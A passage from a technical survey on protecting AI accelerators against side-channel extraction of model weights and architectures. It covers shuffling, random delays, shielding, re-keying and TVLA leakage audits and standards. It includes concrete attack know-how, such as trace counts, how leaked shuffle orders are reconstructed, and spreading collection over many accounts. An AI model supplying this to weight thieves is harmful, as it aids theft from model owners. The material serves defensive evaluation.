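Another problem is that independent random delays partly cancel out. Ten delays of 0 to 20 cycles each add up to 100 cycles on average, with a standard deviation of about 19. A single delay of 0 to 200 cycles has the same average but a standard deviation of 58. Kizhvatov developed an algorithm for generating random delays in embedded software.

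Even without a defence, GPUs spread operations over time, because a warp doesn't always run in the same clock cycle. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues found that averaging three to five clock cycles strengthened the leakage. Spreading an operation evenly over four cycles would multiply the number of traces an attack needs by 16 without averaging and by four with it.

### Shuffling one neuron

The order of the multiplications in a weighted sum doesn't affect the result, apart from rounding, so a chip can shuffle them in every run. Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023), in *BlackJack*, recovered all the weights of a small unprotected network from 100 traces. They argue that an attack on a shuffled neuron with 64 weights would need a trace for every possible order, about $10^{89}$ in total. At 1,000 traces per second, this would take $4 \times 10^{78}$ years.

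But an attacker doesn't have to see every order. The target is in the first position in one trace out of 64, whatever the order of the other multiplications. The table applies the factors above to this neuron.

| What the attacker does | Factor | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the unprotected neuron | 1 | 100 |
| Analyses a single moment of the shuffled neuron | $64^2$ | 409,600 |
| Adds up all 64 moments | 64 | 6,400 |
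| Finds out the order in every trace | 1 | 100 |

Collecting 409,600 traces at 1,000 traces per second takes about seven minutes. Ganesan and colleagues tested their defence with only 1,000 traces, too few to show whether an attack on it would take seven minutes or $10^{78}$ years.

These factors assume that the target leaks the same value wherever it is processed, which is true of a product but not of a partial sum. Suppose the products are 15, 4, 42 and 4. If the chip adds the first product first, the register changes from 0 to 15, but if it adds the second and third before the first, adding the first changes the register from 46 to 61. An attacker who doesn't know the order can easily predict the change only when the target comes first, so adding up all the moments would help less on an accelerator that leaks mainly through partial sums.

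Accelerators also have fewer possible orders of computation. If a chip computes a layer's 512 neurons in four groups of 128, shuffling the groups increases the number of traces an attack needs at most 16-fold. Brosch and colleagues recommend shuffling for small accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at once. They note that it also helps against a probe close enough to isolate one unit, because shuffling still misaligns that unit's traces.

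### When the order itself leaks

A shuffle protects the weights only if the order stays secret. Programs usually generate the order with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one. To choose that entry, the program divides a random number by the length of the remaining list and takes the remainder. Ganesan and colleagues found that this division leaks the numbers involved, so an attacker can reconstruct every swap and put the traces back in order.

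One design moved the shuffling into a dedicated circuit, which added 2.46% to the area of a small processor and 0.56% to the running time. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) kept the shuffling in software but masked the calculation and replaced the vulnerable division. The protected network took 4% to 10% longer to run than an unprotected one.

Puškáč and colleagues tested a neuron with seven inputs on a microcontroller. Without shuffling, the attack recovered a weight from a few hundred traces, so by the rule it should need between 10,000 and 25,000 with shuffling. Even with 50,000, it recovered only the weight's sign. But they didn't try adding up the measurements from the seven moments, and they leave other ways of processing the traces to future work.

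A simpler shuffle picks a random starting point and then continues in the usual order, as the design in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* does for the neurons of a layer. The simplification does not help an attacker who analyses one moment at a time, because each neuron is still equally likely to be processed at any moment. But it makes the order much easier to work out. With 784 operations, the starting point contains only 9.6 bits of information, and every operation in the trace helps to reveal it, while a full shuffle contains about 6,400 bits. Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues warn in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* that earlier work overestimated the security of shuffling and that such simplified versions can be much weaker.

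### A leak that shuffling left behind

In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) attacked a neuron with 784 shuffled multiplications, again on a microcontroller. Under the rule, an attack on a single moment needs more than 600,000 times as many traces as it would without shuffling. They nevertheless recovered part of a weight from 50,000 traces.

For each trace, the attack multiplied the readings from two moments, one near the beginning and one in the last 0.2% of the computation, and correlated the result with its predictions. The chip completes the sum and applies ReLU at the end, and shuffling doesn't move these steps. All the other inputs stayed the same in every run, so the finished sum changed only with the targeted product. This probably explains why the attack worked, although the paper doesn't identify the source of the leak.

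The attack found only the weight's exponent, which gives its approximate size. Mikulec and colleagues assumed that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5, which left 14 possible exponents, so the attack revealed less than 4 bits of a 32-bit weight. Even so, it shows that an owner can't judge how secure a shuffled design is by counting the possible positions. Every step that isn't shuffled, such as the activation function, needs its own protection.

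### Shuffling in the processor

*ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) builds shuffling into a processor so that programs don't have to change. The processor loads several instructions at a time and runs those that don't depend on one another in random order. It can also insert dummy instructions that do no useful work. The table shows attacks on a sum of five products, using up to a million electromagnetic traces.

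| Protection | Extra running time | Traces needed per weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 150 to 670 |
| Dummy instructions | 37.5% | 10,000 to 37,000 |
| Shuffling | 13.7% | 45,000 to 130,000 to narrow four weights to five candidates each; fifth weight not found |
| Both | 41.8% | No weight found |

Dummy instructions varied the running time, so the attackers sorted the traces by length and used only those of similar length. The counts in the table's second row exclude the discarded traces, so the device had to run more times than the table shows.

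Shuffling moved the multiplications up to 13 clock cycles earlier or 19 later, a range of 33 positions. If all positions were equally likely, an attack on one moment would need about 1,100 times as many traces as without shuffling, or 160,000 to 730,000. Adding up the measurements over all 33 positions would reduce this to between 5,000 and 22,000. Narkthong and colleagues don't report such an attack, so the failure of attacks with a million traces is weaker evidence of protection than it seems. However, they did make the test easier for the attacker by providing a signal that marked the exact start of the computation.

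The cost for whole networks was moderate. Shuffling without dummy instructions made six image-recognition networks 9% to 13% slower.

### Random delays for activation functions

*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that hides a different secret, the type of activation function. On their microcontroller, ReLU took 0.02 milliseconds on average, sigmoid 0.45 and tanh 0.52. After they added a random delay to each function, single timings for all three ranged from about 3 to 10 milliseconds.

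The average times were still 6.31 milliseconds for ReLU and 6.81 for tanh, so the gap was half a millisecond, the same as without the defence. If the delays have a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, about 900 timings are enough to tell the two functions apart with 99.99% confidence. Breier and colleagues found no leakage with 5,000 timings for fixed inputs and 5,000 for random ones. But that test compares different inputs to the same function, so it can't show whether an attacker could tell the functions apart.

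The delay has an estimated overhead of 2.8% to 11% for neurons with 4,096 inputs, whose multiplications and additions take about 90 milliseconds. For a neuron with 100 inputs, the arithmetic takes about 2.3 milliseconds, so the same delay would make it almost four times as slow.

### Noise designed to mislead a classifier

Adversarial examples can fool a neural network that an attacker uses to recover an architecture from traces. Yan and colleagues used this as a defence on an FPGA version of Nvidia's NVDLA. They trained their own version of such a network, calculated which disturbances would mislead it, and used ring oscillators to produce them while the victim's network ran.

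One version of the defence leads the attacker to an architecture that performs badly. For small colour photos, the victims' networks were 60.3% accurate on average, while the recovered architectures reached 42.9% after training. With three earlier noise defences, the recovered architectures reached 51.5% to 63.0%. The misleading noise also worked against four other attack networks that Yan and colleagues hadn't used to design it, but it worked less well against most of them, and the architectures they recovered reached 45.1% to 49.9%. Adding the defence to the accelerator increased the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic blocks, by 10.1%.

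The evaluation didn't include an attacker who trains on traces that already contain the noise. Someone who buys the protected product could do this and might learn to ignore the noise. An attacker could also notice the deception, because a copy that is much less accurate than the original is probably wrong.

Yan and colleagues' defence would do little to protect weights. They calculate the noise in advance for each network, so it is about the same in every run and hardly affects a correlation attack.

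### Combining methods

Hiding methods multiply one another's effect if the attacker can't remove them separately. In *Generic Side-Channel Countermeasures for Reconfigurable Devices*, Güneysu and Moradi combined noise generation, random delays and scrambled S-boxes on FPGAs, and they report that the combination can resist first-order attacks even with 100 million traces. The defences that Moradi and colleagues tested on an FPGA also included masking.

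Hiding suits masking particularly well, because each increase in noise costs the attacker more when the secret is split into shares.

### Shields and sealed enclosures

A metal enclosure weakens the radio waves that reach an antenna. If it reduces their amplitude to a hundredth, the signal variance falls to a ten-thousandth, and an attack limited by noise at the antenna needs 10,000 times as many runs. In *Kraken*, measuring from one metre away took 2 million runs per weight, so with such a shield it would take 20 billion. *Kraken* concludes that metal shielding would solve the far-field problem without masking or shuffling.

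Shielding also helps against attacks that need only one trace. Signal amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, so the same shield would cut the range at which the ModelSpy attack can recover a model's architecture from six metres to about six centimetres. Gaps for cooling and cables weaken real shields, though, and the power supply cable carries a signal out of the enclosure unless the owner filters it.

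An attacker who has the device can remove the shield, so Horvath and colleagues consider shielding much less useful in the near field. The heatsink on a desktop GPU gives some incidental protection, because an attacker has to remove it to reach the chip, and doing so could damage the GPU or make it shut down. By contrast, the chip in the Jetson Orin Nano has no metal cover.

Tamper-resistant enclosures go further. Some devices that store banking keys surround their circuits with a mesh of fine wires and erase the keys if anyone breaks the mesh. An accelerator could use the same idea to erase the key that decrypts its model. But the accelerator would have to remove hundreds of watts of heat through the mesh, and the enclosure would need its own power supply to detect an attack while the machine is off. There appears to be no published test of such an enclosure on an AI accelerator.

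### Replacing a key before the attack succeeds

A key that changes after $q$ uses gives the attacker at most $q$ observations, so an attack that needs far more than $q$ fails even on an unprotected chip.

The limit on a secret's use has to be much lower than the number of traces that published attacks need, because an attacker can combine partial information with a search. If an AES-128 engine leaks each key byte once per encryption with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.01, correlation power analysis needs about 2,780 traces, but a limit of 1,000 may still be unsafe. The table gives Shannon's upper bound on what an attacker could learn about the key.

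| Uses per key | Bits learned at an SNR of 0.01 | Bits learned at an SNR of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 11 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 115 | All 128 |

With 1,000 uses, the attacker may have only about 9,000 keys left to try. With 100 uses, 117 bits remain unknown, too many to search. But if a better probe raises the SNR to 0.1, only 18 bits remain, which a computer can search in less than a second. An owner who doesn't know how good the attacker's equipment is should therefore choose a limit of about ten uses per key. At the 625 million blocks per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for an Nvidia B200, that limit would require more than 60 million new keys per second.

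If the chip creates the new keys by encrypting a counter with a master key, the attacker can attack the master key instead, because it encrypts a different number every time. Leakage-resilient key derivation avoids this. The chip starts with the master key and a public random number. For each bit of that number, it encrypts one of two fixed texts with the current key, and the result becomes the next key. After 128 steps, it has a key for one message. Each key along the way encrypts at most two different texts, however many messages the chip processes.

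An attacker can still repeat the same derivation and average away the noise. Suppose this reveals the exact Hamming weight of every S-box output in the first AES round for both texts. Each Hamming weight gives at most about 2.5 bits of information about a key byte, so the two texts together reveal about 5 of its 8 bits. About 47 bits of the whole key then remain unknown, and a computer testing a trillion keys per second could search them in about two minutes. The method therefore still needs a chip whose signals are hard to separate, for example because all the S-boxes work at once.

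ISAP, a finalist in the lightweight cipher competition run by the US standards agency NIST, changes its keys internally in a similar way. In *Security Analysis of Deterministic Re-Keying with Masking & Shuffling*, Udvarhelyi, Bronchain and Standaert describe single-trace attacks as an important threat to such schemes. They also show that adding masking helps little, because the attacker's total effort is the sum, not the product, of the efforts of defeating each protection. For example, if each takes a million operations to defeat, the combination takes two million.

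### Why weights are harder to limit

Owners can't replace a model's weights after every ten uses. They keep the same weights for months, during which a popular model may run billions of times. Replacing weights also achieves less than replacing a session key, because an old version of a model still works, while an old key decrypts only old messages.

Horvath and colleagues note that limits on requests hinder attackers who depend on a service's responses. These limits help less against someone who can also measure the hardware. A language model runs once for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so an answer of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 observations. 20,000 such answers give 20 million, the most BarraCUDA collected on the Jetson Nano. With a limit of 200 answers a day per account, collecting that many would take 100 days with one account or one day with 100 accounts.

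An insider who can record the inputs doesn't need an account. If a GPU runs a model 50 times per second for ordinary customers, it reaches 20 million runs in less than five days.

The owner can also change how the chip represents the weights without changing what the network does. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input weights of 2 and 4, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. Multiplying the input weights by 5 and dividing the 3 by 5 gives weights of 10, 20 and 0.6, and the network's answers stay the same. If the owner regularly picks new factors, the attacker can't simply combine traces from before and after a change. But the attacker needs to recover only one version, since each works as well as the original. Factors that are powers of two would change only the exponents of floating-point weights, and other factors cause rounding errors. No published test appears to have measured how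 many more traces an attacker needs against this defence.

The nearest tested defence, which Kurian and colleagues built for Google's Edge TPU, chooses at random between several trained versions of each layer. With four equally likely versions, a prediction for one of them is right in only a quarter of the runs, so the attack needs about 16 times as many traces as without the defence. An attacker who can tell from the trace which version ran needs only four times as many.

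Controlling physical access is therefore the most effective way to cap observations of weights in a data centre. Locked racks, cameras and staff checks limit who can place a probe and for how long. Splitting a large model across many GPUs also helps, because a probe on one GPU can expose only the weights which that GPU processes.

Limits on the use of a secret do not work for a device sold to customers. A camera that analyses 30 images per second runs its network 20 million times in about eight days of normal use. A counter that stopped the camera before then would make it useless, so the manufacturer can only make each trace less informative.

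## Audits: measuring leakage and reading a trace bound

A limit on traces protects a secret only if the owner knows roughly how many traces an attack on that chip would take. An auditor can attack the chip, test statistically whether its traces depend on the data, or estimate how much information each trace carries. Schneider's doctoral thesis (2022) divides evaluation methods the same way. Most published evaluations of masked accelerators use a statistical test, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which is quick and doesn't require a skilled attacker.

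### How TVLA works

*A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015) describes the test for chips that run AES. The auditor keeps the key constant and records two groups of traces. The chip encrypts the same text in every run of the first group and a new random text in each run of the second. The auditor alternates between the groups because a slow change, such as warming, could otherwise look like a difference between them.

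For each moment in the trace, the auditor calculates Welch's t statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar X_A - \bar X_B}{\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}}$$

Here $\bar X$ is a group's average reading, $s$ is the standard deviation of its readings and $n$ is its number of traces. The denominator is the typical size of the difference in averages that noise alone would cause.

Suppose the two groups of readings average 50.5 and 50, each with a standard deviation of 10. With 10,000 traces per group, $t$ is 3.5, and with 20,000 it is 5. The chip leaks equally in both cases, but only the second result crosses the usual threshold of 4.5.

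If there is no leakage, $t$ falls outside ±4.5 only about seven times in a million. Goodwill and colleagues still require two independent experiments, and a chip fails only if $t$ crosses the threshold at the same point in the trace and in the same direction in both. They also run hundreds of tests that sort the random traces by a value inside the cipher, such as one bit of an S-box output.

An unprotected smart card failed the leakage t-test after four minutes of recording, with a $t$ of up to 74.9. A masked AES circuit passed after three hours, with no $t$ above 3.94. That circuit didn't allow repeated encryptions of the same text with the same key, so the researchers could run only the tests based on internal values.

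### How small a leak the test can find

Let $d$ be the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the readings. With $n$ traces in each group, the expected value of $t$ is $d\sqrt{n/2}$. For a difference of 0.01, reaching an expected $t$ of 4.5 takes

$$n = \frac{2 \times 4.5^2}{0.01^2} = 405{,}000$$

traces per group. Even then, the test finds the leak only about half the time, because the measured $t$ varies around its expected value and is as likely to be below it as above. The general formula, which follows from the one that Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, use for planning such tests, is

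$$n = \frac{2\,(4.5 + z)^2}{d^2}$$

where $z$ is 0 for a 50% chance of detection and 1.64 for 95%.

| Difference between the averages (standard deviations) | Traces per group, 50% detection | Traces per group, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,050 | 7,550 |
| 0.04 | 25,300 | 47,200 |
| 0.01 | 405,000 | 755,000 |
| 0.001 | 40.5 million | 75.5 million |

If a chip fails only when it crosses the threshold in two independent experiments, a chip with a leak that each experiment has a 50% chance of detecting will fail only a quarter of the time.

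Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on three small chips to find out how large a difference must be to matter in practice. The smallest difference that reliably let them recover part of the key was about 0.04. They argue that auditors should also consider differences of 0.001, because researchers have successfully attacked masked hardware using up to 500 million traces.

### What a fail and a pass mean

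Failing a TVLA test shows that the signal depends on the data, but not that anyone could recover the secret. Horvath and colleagues explain that TVLA responds to any leakage, including leakage that a correlation attack can't exploit. BarraCUDA needed far more traces to recover weights than to find when they leak.

The leakage a test detects may come from data that isn't secret. Kurian and colleagues' defence for Google's Edge TPU switches at random between versions of the weights. In their test with 100,000 traces, it lowered the highest $t$ from 312 to 101 in the second layer of a small network, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. They attribute the first-layer result to the inputs, which differ between the two groups of traces and which the defence doesn't hide.

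The value of $t$ is also a poor measure of how much a chip leaks, because it grows with the number of traces. Kurian and colleagues used a stronger version of the defence to bring most of the second layer below 4.5, but they tested it with only 20,000 traces. With that many traces, a $t$ of 4.5 corresponds to a difference of 0.064 standard deviations. The same difference would give a $t$ of 10 with 100,000 traces and 45 with 2 million.

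A pass is even easier to misread. *POLARIS* (2025) describes a chip as protected "with 99.999% confidence" if $t$ stays within 4.5, and Dubey and colleagues call their masked accelerator BoMaNet secure with 99.99% confidence. These percentages are the chance that a moment without leakage stays below the threshold, so they don't measure how likely it is that a moment that passes is free of leakage. With 100,000 traces per group, a real difference of 0.01 standard deviations would also pass about 99% of the time.

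A pass therefore means only that an auditor found no leakage with one measurement set-up, one test order, one choice of fixed data and a given number of traces. *Rosita++* (2021), which describes a tool for removing leakage from cryptographic code, warns that other fixed inputs or more traces could still reveal significant leakage.

### Published criticisms and proposed remedies

The auditor tests every point in a trace, but the threshold of 4.5 assumes a single test, as *Rosita++* points out. A leak-free chip whose traces have a million independent samples would cross it about seven times by chance. One remedy is to raise the threshold for longer traces. Keeping the total risk of a false alarm at 1% over a million samples takes a threshold of about 5.7, and the auditor then needs about 44% more traces to detect the same leak with 95% probability.

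The second experiment that Goodwill and colleagues require also solves this problem if the threshold is strict, because a chance crossing rarely happens twice at the same moment. The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard based on TVLA, accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm at each moment. Whitnall and Oswald calculate that, at that threshold, a leak-free chip would fail more than half the time if its traces had 600 or more independent samples.

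The choice of fixed data can hide a leak completely. Suppose a chip's power depends on the Hamming weight of a byte. If the fixed text produces the byte 00001111, its Hamming weight is 4, which is also the average for random bytes. The two groups then have the same average power, however many traces you collect. Goodwill and colleagues therefore choose a fixed text that makes certain bytes zero in the middle of the encryption.

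The test can also make the opposite error and detect data that nobody needs to protect, which *WiP* (Saarinen, 2022) treats as a false positive. *The uncertainty of Side-Channel Analysis* (2020) describes a common remedy, where evaluators keep one internal value constant and let the rest of the data vary. This makes the test more reliable but gives the auditor more settings to choose. For neural networks, the auditor can compare a fixed weight with random weights while handling inputs the same way in both groups, as BarraCUDA did to locate leaks. Any difference must then come from the weights, but the auditor has to be able to load different weights onto the chip.

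The t-test's most serious weakness for masked designs is that it compares only averages, so a correctly masked chip passes even if an attacker could combine the shares. *Leakage Assessment Methodology* (Schneider and Moradi, 2015) extends the test to higher orders. The auditor combines the readings as in a second-order attack and applies the t-test to the results. If the shares leak at different moments, the auditor has to test pairs of moments, and a trace with only 10,000 samples has about 50 million pairs.

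A chi-squared test, which compares how many readings from each group fall into each of several ranges, can also detect differences in spread or shape. However, its result depends on the number of ranges. When Mikulec and colleagues tried it on a shuffled neuron, the most sensitive number varied between 10 and 50. They propose the Anderson–Darling test instead, which sorts the readings from both groups by size and checks how evenly the groups are mixed along the whole list.

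In one of their experiments, with 25,000 traces per group, $t$ never reached 4.5, while the new test crossed its equivalent threshold at three of 108,300 points in time. Chance alone would produce about 0.7 crossings on average, so three are only moderate evidence of leakage. The evidence is stronger because an attack using the new test's two highest peaks also recovered the weight's exponent, while the t-test's highest peaks were less useful.

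An auditor can also use higher-order tests to determine how many shares an attacker would have to combine. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, recommends using such tests to determine a design's "security order". The auditor can then estimate how many traces an attack would need from this order and the measured noise.

### Turning a pass into a trace bound

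Suppose a chip passes with 2 million traces, or 1 million per group. By the formula above, the test had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.0087 standard deviations. If the fixed input makes the targeted value differ from its average by one standard deviation of the signal, which is a typical amount, this difference is about equal to the correlation an attacker could exploit. By Mangard's estimate, an attack needs about 370,000 traces to exploit a correlation of 0.0087.

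A clean test with 2 million traces therefore supports a bound of about 370,000 traces. To rule out an attack that uses a given number of traces, an auditor needs to test with about 5.4 times as many. The bound is higher if the fixed input moves the targeted value further from its average, but the test gives no bound if the input leaves the value at its average.

*Confident Leakage Assessment*, by Bache, Plump and Güneysu, proposes a framework based on confidence intervals, which show how large a leak the measurements still allow, not just a pass or fail. If $t$ is 2 at some moment with 1 million traces per group, the 95% interval for the difference between the group means runs from almost 0 to 0.0056 standard deviations.

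### Audits by attack

An auditor can also attack the chip and report the success rate or key rank for different numbers of traces. A success proves that the secret is at risk, which TVLA can't do. The value of a failure depends on how many times the auditor repeated the attack. If 20 attacks with separate sets of 100,000 traces all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that this attack's success rate at 100,000 traces is below 14%. If the auditor instead runs a single attack with all 2 million traces and it fails, the success rate at 2 million traces could still be as high as 95%, at the same confidence level.

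Reordering the same traces doesn't count as a new attack. Mikulec and colleagues averaged their results over ten random orders of the same 50,000 traces. This makes the results for small numbers of traces more reliable, but at 50,000 every order contains all the traces, so the final rank comes from a single attack.

The result also depends on the auditor's skill. For example, the attack on the rebuilt ModuloNET with masking turned off was probably far from optimal. A better attacker might succeed even if such an audit doesn't.

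### Audits by information

The third method doesn't depend on a particular attack. The auditor groups the traces by the targeted value to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which limits how much information one reading can provide.

With 2 million traces and 256 possible values, noise alone produces an apparent SNR of about 0.00013. If the auditor measures exactly this, the true SNR could be as high as 0.00002 at 95% confidence. At that SNR, an attacker would need at least about 520,000 traces to recover an 8-bit value with certainty, by the information bound.

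| Audit with 2 million traces that finds nothing | Bound at 95% confidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| TVLA | Correlation attack needs at least about 370,000 traces | Fixed input has a typical effect on the targeted value |
| 20 separate attacks | Success rate below 14% at 100,000 traces | Nobody has a better attack |
| SNR measurement | Any attack on one reading per trace needs at least about 520,000 traces | Noise is normally distributed |

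All three bounds also assume that the attacker's equipment is no better than the auditor's. A probe that doubles the SNR halves the first and third bounds. An attacker who combines several moments of one trace can reduce them further.

### What the standards require

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17825, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), applies to modules at security levels 3 and 4, the two highest in the related standard ISO/IEC 19790. The tests are meant to be repeatable and moderately priced, and cover only first-order attacks. Testing for correlation power analysis and higher-order attacks is optional.

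ISO acknowledges that, because the auditor treats the chip as a closed box, its tests can provide only low to medium assurance, and an attacker with more resources may succeed against a chip that has passed. The tests also do not cover leakage from keys moving over connections inside the chip.

The 2016 edition set sample sizes of 10,000 traces for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. Whitnall and Oswald calculate that a single test with these sample sizes would detect a difference of 0.01 only 7% and 35% of the time, respectively, even with the lenient 5% threshold. The 2024 edition updated the test methods and sets the criteria for passing in an annex. It also recommends different criteria for simple devices and for devices with complex software, which would matter for GPUs.

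FIPS 140-3 is the main security standard for cryptographic modules in the US and Canada. Saarinen reported in 2022 that the standard requires laboratories to test how well side-channel countermeasures work, and he expected levels 3 and 4 to use the ISO/IEC 17825 tests. A laboratory can fail a module without recovering a key.

Common Criteria, an international certification scheme used for smart cards, relies on attacks instead. According to Whitnall and Oswald, laboratories try the most effective known attacks, as chosen by an expert group called JHAS. This approach is more demanding, but the list of attacks is confidential, so a buyer can't check which ones a certified product resisted.

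ISO/IEC 17825 and FIPS 140-3 cover cryptographic modules, and ISO gives keys, passwords, PINs and biometric data as examples of protected values. An accelerator could therefore have a certified encryption engine and still leak weights from its multiply-and-add units.

### Simulation before manufacture

Designers can look for leakage before a chip is made, when the design is still easy to change. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) describes the usual method. Software simulates the circuit for many inputs and records every signal that changes, and a rule such as the Hamming distance turns the changes into predicted power. The designer can then run the same statistical tests as on a real chip and trace a leak to the part of the circuit that causes it.

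The simulation often leaves out unintended electrical effects in the wiring, drops in the supply voltage and differences between manufactured chips, so Sanjaya and colleagues consider it less accurate than measurement. These omissions can change the result for masked designs, because voltage drops can couple the shares.

Predicting a trace count from a simulation also requires an assumption about noise. If the real noise has half the standard deviation that the designer assumed, a correlation attack needs a quarter of the predicted traces, or a sixteenth if the secret is split into two shares.

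### What accelerator makers have published

There appears to be no side-channel evaluation by a maker of AI accelerators that gives a trace count. The closest is an academic study of the Edge TPU by Kurian and colleagues, who received feedback from Google employees and some funding from the company. When the BarraCUDA researchers reported their attack to Nvidia, the company acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

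Manufacturers may well test their chips privately, but without published results, customers have to rely on academic attacks. These usually cover older or smaller chips and show only that a certain number of traces was enough for the attack to succeed.

### A pass at 2 million traces and an attack with 20 million

BoMaNet showed no first-order leakage from its weights in 2 million traces, and BarraCUDA used up to 20 million traces to recover weights from a Jetson Nano. An auditor cannot conclude from these two results that BoMaNet is weaker than the Jetson Nano, or that an attacker with 20 million traces would break it.

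BoMaNet's 2 million traces came from an FPGA board made for side-channel measurements, while the 20 million came from a Jetson Nano, a noisy commercial GPU. The same leak would take far fewer traces to detect on the FPGA, so 2 million traces there could be a stricter test than 20 million on the GPU. Testing BoMaNet with its random numbers switched off is more informative than this comparison, because that test showed clear leakage and so confirmed that the equipment could detect it.

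The auditor can't conclude that BoMaNet would resist an attack with 20 million traces either. By the calculation above, passing the test supports a bound of about 370,000 traces for a first-order correlation attack. Ruling out an attack with 20 million would take about 108 million traces, or about a year at Dubey and colleagues' recording speed. Using two fixed inputs, one that pushes the targeted value two standard deviations above its average and one that pushes it two below, would make the difference four times as large and reduce the requirement to about 7 million traces, or three and a half weeks.

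Before accepting even the lower bound, the auditor should look into two details of the published test. The first is that $t$ crossed the threshold at the start of the computation. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the input pixels, which differ between the groups. The auditor can check this by repeating the test with the same inputs in both groups but different weights.

Second, $t$ never crossed the threshold afterwards. Each trace has 15 million samples and covers about 3 million clock cycles. Even if only one sample per cycle were independent, about 20 samples should have crossed it by chance. Noise that lasts for many cycles could explain why none did, but so could processing that also hides small leaks.

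Attackers could also combine the two shares, and the second-order tests of BoMaNet don't show how many traces that would take.

The auditor could reasonably certify that masking removed the first-order leakage visible without it, and that a first-order correlation attack with similar equipment would probably need more than about 370,000 traces. The auditor should also state in the certificate the assumption about the fixed inputs, and that the number of traces needed for a second-order attack is unknown.
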